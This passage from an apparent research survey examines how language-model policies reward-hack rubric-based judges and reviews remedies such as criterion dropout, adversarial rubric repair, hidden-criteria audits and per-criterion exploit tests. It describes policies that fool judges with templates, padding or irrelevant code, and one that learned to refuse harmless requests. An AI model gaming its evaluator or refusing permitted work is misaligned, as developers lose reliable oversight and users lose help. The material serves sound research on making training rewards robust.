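Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than an answer that is better in several ways. The researchers call this an intuition, not an established mechanism. Dropping criteria also doesn't protect against a template that satisfies many of them at once.

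The answers fit the explanation fairly well. Without dropout, answers late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. With half the criteria dropped, the reference judge accepted 55.9% of "comparison" criteria in science, up from 41.9%, but only 63.4% of criteria asking for an example, up from 59.5%. Dropout's advantage also lasted through a second pass over the training questions, so it did more than postpone the decline by a few hundred steps.

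Dropping too many criteria or emphasising the wrong ones can do harm. At 60% dropout, the late reference score in medicine was half a point lower than without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what mattered. A method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most scored 1.2 points lower. It may have increased the pressure on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

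*DRACO* (2026) uses a predictable rule instead of a random one, dropping criteria that nearly every answer passes. On its criteria for AI agents, the untrained policy failed to protect secret values 81.8% of the time but used a forbidden tool only 2.8% of the time, so the criterion about tools seldom counts. Dropping that criterion does no harm when every answer in a group passes it, but creates a blind spot if the rule still drops it when an answer fails.

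Random dropout needs a long list of criteria. It has no effect on a rubric of three, and most of the human lists in *RubricBench* have only four to six. It is also as likely to drop important criteria as trivial ones. If a criterion concerns a dangerous drug dose, then about half the time the policy isn't penalised for getting the dose wrong. The researchers suggest exempting such criteria but did not test this. Like any random selection, dropout also can't add a criterion that nobody wrote.

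### Removing near-duplicates together

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. One medical question in the training data asks at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria require the answer to say that the injury becomes rare after about age 5. If the program drops one of them, the other two still reward the same sentence.

If a requirement appears in $r$ criteria and the program drops each independently with probability $f$, the requirement disappears entirely with probability $f^r$. For three criteria and a 50% dropout rate, that is 12.5%. If the program always drops exactly eight of the 16 criteria, the probability is 10%. Block Dropout, introduced in the same paper, keeps or drops the three criteria together as one block, which raises the probability to 50%.

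A program builds the blocks once, before training. It converts each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning and links any two criteria whose vectors have a similarity of at least 0.62. Linked criteria form a block, unless the block would be so large that it probably contains different requirements.

In the researchers' comparison, Block Dropout had a higher late reference score than ordinary dropout in both fields and at all three model sizes, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Most of these figures come from single runs, and the results from the one repeated setting are a reason for caution. In that setting, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, ordinary dropout scored 26.2% and 23.1% in two runs, and Block Dropout scored 25.1% and 25.9%. The reported advantage of 2.8 points uses only the later run of each method. Averaging the runs reduces it to less than 1 point.

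The same repeats cast doubt on the smaller gains from ordinary dropout. Without dropout, this model scored 23.2%, so one run showed a 3-point gain and the other showed none. The largest model's 2-point gain in medicine could easily be chance. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, especially because a dropout rate of 30% produced nearly the same result.

### Repairing the list before training

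Filling a gap requires finding it first, and RubricArmor does this by attacking the rubric. In the Paris example, the loop would run as follows:

1. A model writes an initial rubric, which checks only the name of the capital.
2. An attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion despite a serious flaw, and names the flaw. Here it names Paris but places it in Asia.
3. A verifier marks the answer on each criterion. The attack continues only if the answer passes them all.
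4. A quality judge confirms that the flaw is really there and substantially lowers the answer's quality.
5. A repair model revises the rubric, for example by adding a criterion about the continent.
6. The verifier marks the answer again, and it must now fail at least one criterion. A reviewer also checks that the revision detects the flaw and preserves the other valid criteria.

The next attack targets the revised rubric. The loop stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. The rubric then stays fixed during training.

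Yang and colleagues measured how often the resulting rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score. Average accuracy over nine test sets rose from 70.11% with the initial rubrics to 77.09%. The best competing method reached 73.97%.

They also tested the loop with parts removed. When the attacker only described possible flaws, without writing an answer containing them, accuracy was 71.69%. When it wrote an answer that passed the rubric, but without a deliberate flaw or a judge confirming one, accuracy was 72.80%. So asking a model to criticise its own rubric helps much less than making it produce a flawed answer that passes. On one set of difficult chat comparisons, criticism alone lowered accuracy from 74.67% to 69.08%, probably because some of the imagined flaws led to criteria that penalised good answers.

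On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, so most repairs must have reworded or replaced criteria. Many of them probably made a criterion state the correct fact or result, as the instructions encourage. Accuracy rose by nearly 13 points on JudgeBench's mathematics questions, compared with 4 points on RM-Bench's chat questions. RubricArmor may help on mathematics for much the same reason as making the judge answer first, since in both cases the result is worked out before the judge marks the answer. These accuracy figures don't measure coverage, because one good criterion can be enough to pick the better of two answers.

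The repaired rubrics also produced better policies. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 user requests, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. On one benchmark that corrects for answer length, the smallest model's win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with RubricArmor and to 18.2% with the initial rubrics. The difference was much smaller for the strongest model, which reached 42.4% with RubricArmor and 41.7% with the initial rubrics. The policies also improved on HealthBench's hard medical questions, although their training included no medical rubrics written by physicians.

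Better policies are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the researchers did not track training and reference scores over time. GPT-4.1 judged the general benchmarks, and a smaller version of it was the judge during training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 was one of the judges that a policy learned to fool.

RubricArmor's main weakness is that a single model writes the rubric, attacks it, confirms the flaws and approves the repairs. If that model accepts an assumed 3% interest rate in the savings question, it won't flag the assumption at any stage. Three failed attacks therefore show only that this model found no more flaws. Yang and colleagues also warn that errors by the quality judge can spread into the revised rubric.

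### Repairing how the judge applies a criterion

A complete list of criteria is of little use if the judge gives credit for things the answer doesn't contain. To measure this, *MetaRubric* took 1,000 answers a policy had written during training and had a model delete everything needed to meet a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%.

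As a remedy, *MetaRubric* uses the lowest of three marks for each criterion: whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Removing both these checks and a limit on credit for answers that make unsupported claims elsewhere lowered the final scores on two medical benchmarks by 1.2 and 2.6 points.

For criteria with a definite answer, a program can replace part of the judgement. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on questions about images. If a criterion requires a particular time, for example, one model extracts the time from the answer without seeing the correct time, so it can't copy it by mistake. A program then compares the extracted time with the correct one. A language model assesses the criteria that need judgement. It sees a written reference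 but not the image, so it can't use the image to fill in what the answer leaves out. Across 15 benchmarks, this method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training only on checks of the final answer.

### Criteria that change with the policy

A rubric repaired before training can't adapt to flaws that appear only during training. Shao and colleagues give an example from DR Tulu, whose policy began to put irrelevant code in its research reports, which the initial criteria did not penalise. A model that compared the policy's answers identified the code and wrote adaptive criteria to penalise it, and the policy then used less code.

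A controlled comparison in *RARE* supports the same claim. For each of three types of video script, Tian and colleagues took the policy from just before the first accepted revision of the criteria. They trained one copy with the old criteria and another with the revised ones, each for 20 more steps. The revised criteria led to better scripts in all three cases, on measures that stayed the same throughout. Because both copies started from the same policy, the difference is easier to attribute to the revision than a difference between two whole training runs would be. But 20 steps are too few to show whether the policy would learn to exploit the new criteria.

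The danger is that whoever writes the criteria may follow the policy instead of correcting it. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics* (a different system from *EvoRubric*), tested this more directly than most. They trained a rubric writer and a policy together, starting from the same model. At each step, the policy writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics from the question alone, and a judge scores every answer on every rubric. The policy earns its average score. The rubric writer earns a reward for four things:

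- its rubrics give the answers different scores;
- the criteria within a rubric differ from each other;
- the rubrics resemble an existing human-written one;
- the policy's answers improve on the human-written rubric after the policy revises them with the new one.

In another version, the researchers removed the human-written rubrics and rewarded the rubric writer if revised answers scored higher on its own rubric. The criteria can then easily drift. Suppose the rubric writer requires answers to open with a summary, and the policy's answers fail because they lack one. Given this criterion, the policy adds summaries and the revised answers pass. The rubric writer earns its reward even if the answers are no more useful than before.

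The table compares the two versions for a policy with 4 billion parameters. HealthBench supplied the training questions, and the last two benchmarks test general abilities:

| Policy | HealthBench (hard questions) | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first round | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.6 | 15.1 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 15.8 | 11.4 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| Changing rubrics with a human anchor | 20.8 | 16.4 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
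| Changing rubrics without a human anchor | 18.9 | 11.3 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Without the human anchor, the policy improved on HealthBench but fell below its starting level on the other three benchmarks. The policy trained on fixed human-written rubrics declined in the same way, so narrow medical training seems to be at least part of the cause. Drift could also have contributed, and Ding and colleagues warn that training both models together may amplify shared biases. The better result with the anchor shows that human-written criteria can usefully guide a rubric writer even when training on them directly works poorly. The same judge scored the answers in training and in the tests, so none of these figures would show whether the policy had learned to exploit that judge.

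Rewarding rubrics for giving answers different scores creates the same blind spot as DR Tulu's selection rule, because the rubric writer then has no reason to include a criterion that every answer fails. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), by contrast, the rubric writer sees only the task and keeps requirements that every acceptable answer must meet, even if they don't distinguish between the current answers.

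A criterion can separate two answers without testing for what is wrong with the worse one. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), the rubric writer sees the answers before it writes the criteria, and a separate judge with frozen parameters applies them. For a physics question about angular momentum, the rubric writer at first produced criteria that both answers met, such as including step-by-step reasoning. After training, its rubrics favoured the better answer. The worse answer relied on an implausibly high speed of rotation, but one of the new criteria required only that an answer mention the exact values it used. A policy could meet that criterion by clearly stating an implausible value.

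Lowering the weight of criteria that the policy has mastered also risks letting it neglect basic requirements again, since doing so then has little effect on its score. *AMARIS* (2026) instructs the rubric writer to lower these weights so that the policy will pursue harder goals, but to avoid drastic changes while training is going well.

### What keeps changing criteria from drifting

*MetaRubric* lets a model clarify a criterion in the initial rubric, for instance by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", but not change what the criterion requires. The system accepts a revision only if the judge then agrees more closely with a reference panel on answers set aside for this purpose, and a separate review confirms that the meaning has stayed the same. These rules guard against drift, but they also prevent the system from adding a requirement that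 the initial rubric lacked.

The sequence of revisions may matter more than the finished rubric. When the researchers trained a new policy with the final rubric alone, its score on HealthBench's hard questions rose from 8.83 to 9.04, compared with 13.02 for the full method. On a dental benchmark, it rose from 20.59 to 21.78, compared with 26.35. The final rubric produced only 5.0% and 20.7% of the full method's gains. Ordinary training with a fixed rubric scored higher, at 10.56 and 23.18, so criteria tuned to a trained policy may even be worse for a policy that is just starting. Each result comes from a single run.

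Some tasks provide a stronger anchor because the final answer is either right or wrong. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, trained agents to answer questions that take several searches, such as when the university where a certain professor taught was founded. After each action, a model writes three criteria for it and gives it a score $s_t$. The agent learns from these scores, and training pushes the model to make them add up to the final result $R$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

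$$\text{loss}=\Big(\sum_t s_t-R\Big)^2+\lambda\,D$$

$D$ measures how far the model's wording of the criteria has moved from its wording before this stage of training, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Without it, the model could turn its criteria into meaningless text that happened to produce convenient scores. If the agent learned to get high scores from the model with searches that led nowhere, $R$ would stay at 0, and the model would learn to lower its scores.

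On one benchmark, the agent answered 42.8% of questions correctly with this method, 38.0% when three fixed criteria replaced the changing ones, and 39.8% with no written criteria. The 3-point gain over no written criteria could be due to chance, because the test had only 500 questions. The anchor ties the scores to a correct answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the criteria cover much. When the researchers asked for nine criteria per action, the model covered only about three distinct themes. Most requests that need a rubric also have no single correct answer to serve as $R$.

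Adaptive criteria can therefore close gaps that show up in the policy's answers, as with the irrelevant code. There is much less reason to expect them to close gaps that all the answers share. A strict anchor makes drift less likely but leaves less room for new requirements.

### Hidden criteria and independent judges

Developers need an audit to find out whether these remedies have worked. One kind of audit uses hidden criteria, which the developer keeps out of training and uses only to check the policy. In the earlier example, the judge always examined the same four of ten requirements, and the policy met three of the other six before training but only one afterwards. With hidden criteria for those six, the developer would see the share met fall from 50% to 17% while the training score rose to 1.0. Checking 50 answers, each on one randomly chosen hidden criterion, would be enough to detect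 this fall, since the standard error would be at most about 7 points.

The model that wrote the training rubric is a poor choice to write the hidden criteria because it will probably leave out the same things. A different model, a domain expert or a search through different documents should give a more independent list. Two lists can still share an omission. For example, the policies of Mahmoud and colleagues scored higher on physicians' criteria, but judges without a rubric found the policies' answers worse. An audit should therefore include some comparisons made without any list.

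An independent reference judge has a different purpose, to detect credit that the training judge gave wrongly. *Rubric Dropout* tests with different criteria as well as a different judge, which makes the check broader. But the researchers acknowledge that the reference judge's errors might change as the policy changes, so they also looked at the answers and at which criteria the training judge credited wrongly. Liu and colleagues also discovered by reading answers that their policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, after a strong reference judge had approved of it.

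### Attacking each criterion

Developers can also audit the criteria before anyone trains on them. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, did this for general rubrics that apply to many requests. They checked four properties:

- Structure: each criterion should concern one observable behaviour and say clearly when it applies.
- Reliability: different judges should agree, and rewording a criterion should not change the scores much.
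- Fit with human preferences: the rubric should help a judge choose the answer that people preferred.
- Resistance to attack: a bad answer should not be able to score well.

To test resistance, an attacker writes answers that should score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. For example, a shop's policy might allow 30 days to return electronics, and a fluent answer might promise 60. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 10. A verifier from another company, which doesn't see the score, decides whether the answer is an exploit. If $J_i$ is the judge's score for attack $i$ and $V_i$ is 1 when the verifier finds an exploit, the rate of successful exploits over $N$ attacks is

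$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[J_i\ge 7]\,V_i$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the judge gave at least 7 points and 0 otherwise. Roy and colleagues used 500 attacks per criterion.

Agreement between judges was a poor guide to resistance to exploits, since judges can agree on a score because the same answer misleads them all. Among the six sources of rubrics in the study, the one with the lowest agreement also had the lowest exploit rate, at 29.7%, while the one with the second-highest agreement had the highest exploit rate, at 51.7%.

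The researchers then had a model revise the weak criteria, for instance by capping the score or stating what should not earn credit. They kept a revision only if it lowered the exploit rate without making judges noticeably less consistent. The exploit rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement went from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Allowing agreement to fall to 0.488 lowered the exploit rate to 29.9%.

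More than a third of attacks still succeeded after the more cautious revision. The revised rubric also made judges no better at choosing the answer people preferred (64.9% accuracy, compared with 65.0% before). The exploit rates are uncertain. When the verifier reported an exploit, the majority of three human annotators agreed 72.7% of the time, so about a quarter of the reported exploits may not be real. But a stronger attacker might find more exploits. And because each attack targets an existing criterion, the test can't detect missing criteria.

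### When an audit guides training

An audit becomes less informative once a developer acts on its results. In the example with ten requirements, suppose a hidden criterion shows that the policy neglects requirement 7, and the developer adds that requirement to the four the judge always examines. As with the predictable extra check, the policy starts meeting requirement 7 but drops the one other requirement it still met outside those four. The policy now passes the audit on requirement 7, but the repair was worthwhile only if requirement 7 matters more than the dropped one. To find out, the developer needs hidden criteria that weren't used in the repair.

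An audit also stops giving an unbiased estimate once it is used to choose between candidates, even if the policy never trains on its scores. Suppose a developer has 20 rubrics, each with a true exploit rate of 40%, and tests each with 100 attacks. The lowest measured rate will be about 31% on average, purely by chance. If the developer keeps that rubric and reports its result, the exploit rate will seem to have fallen by 9 points although nothing has improved. Testing the rubric on a fresh set of attacks would give an estimate of about 40%.

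Luck is a smaller problem in *PReMISE* because it uses more attacks. But the exploit rate guided the revisions, so the revised criteria may suit the particular attacker, judge and verifier used, and a fresh set of attacks from the same attacker would not be a fully independent test. Roy and colleagues leave the use of these rubrics in training to future work. *Rubric Dropout* has a milder version of the problem in medicine, where its 2.0-point gain comes from the best of five dropout rates compared on the same test questions.

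A practical arrangement is to keep two audits. The developer can consult one as often as necessary to find faults, choose rubrics and decide when to stop training. The other uses different criteria and, if possible, a different judge, and stays sealed until those decisions are final. If its results lead to more changes, it becomes part of the first audit and the developer needs a new sealed one. Each new audit takes more work, but otherwise the policy would pass because the developer had trained it for the old one.

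| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dropout | Tricks that satisfy a few criteria on a fixed list | Almost none | Can't add a missing criterion; the training judge still overrates answers |
| Block Dropout | Near-duplicates that keep rewarding the same trick | Grouping similar criteria once before training | Small advantage over ordinary dropout, mostly from single runs |
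| Attack and repair before training (RubricArmor) | Missing or vague criteria | Up to seven rounds of model calls per question | One model attacks, confirms and repairs, so its own omissions can survive |
| Separate marks for evidence, or checks by a program | Credit for content that an answer lacks | Extra marks, or criteria with a definite answer | Covers only the criteria on the list |
| Revising criteria during training | Flaws that appear as the policy changes | Writing and checking new criteria throughout training | Can miss what every answer lacks; may drift without an anchor |
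| Hidden criteria | Neglect of requirements outside the training rubric | A second list, preferably from another source | Both lists may omit the same requirement |
| Independent reference judge | Criteria that the training judge credits wrongly | Regular use of a more expensive judge | The policy may fool it too |
| Attacks on each criterion (*PReMISE*) | Criteria that a bad answer can satisfy | Hundreds of attacks per criterion | Depends on the attacker and verifier; can't find a missing criterion |
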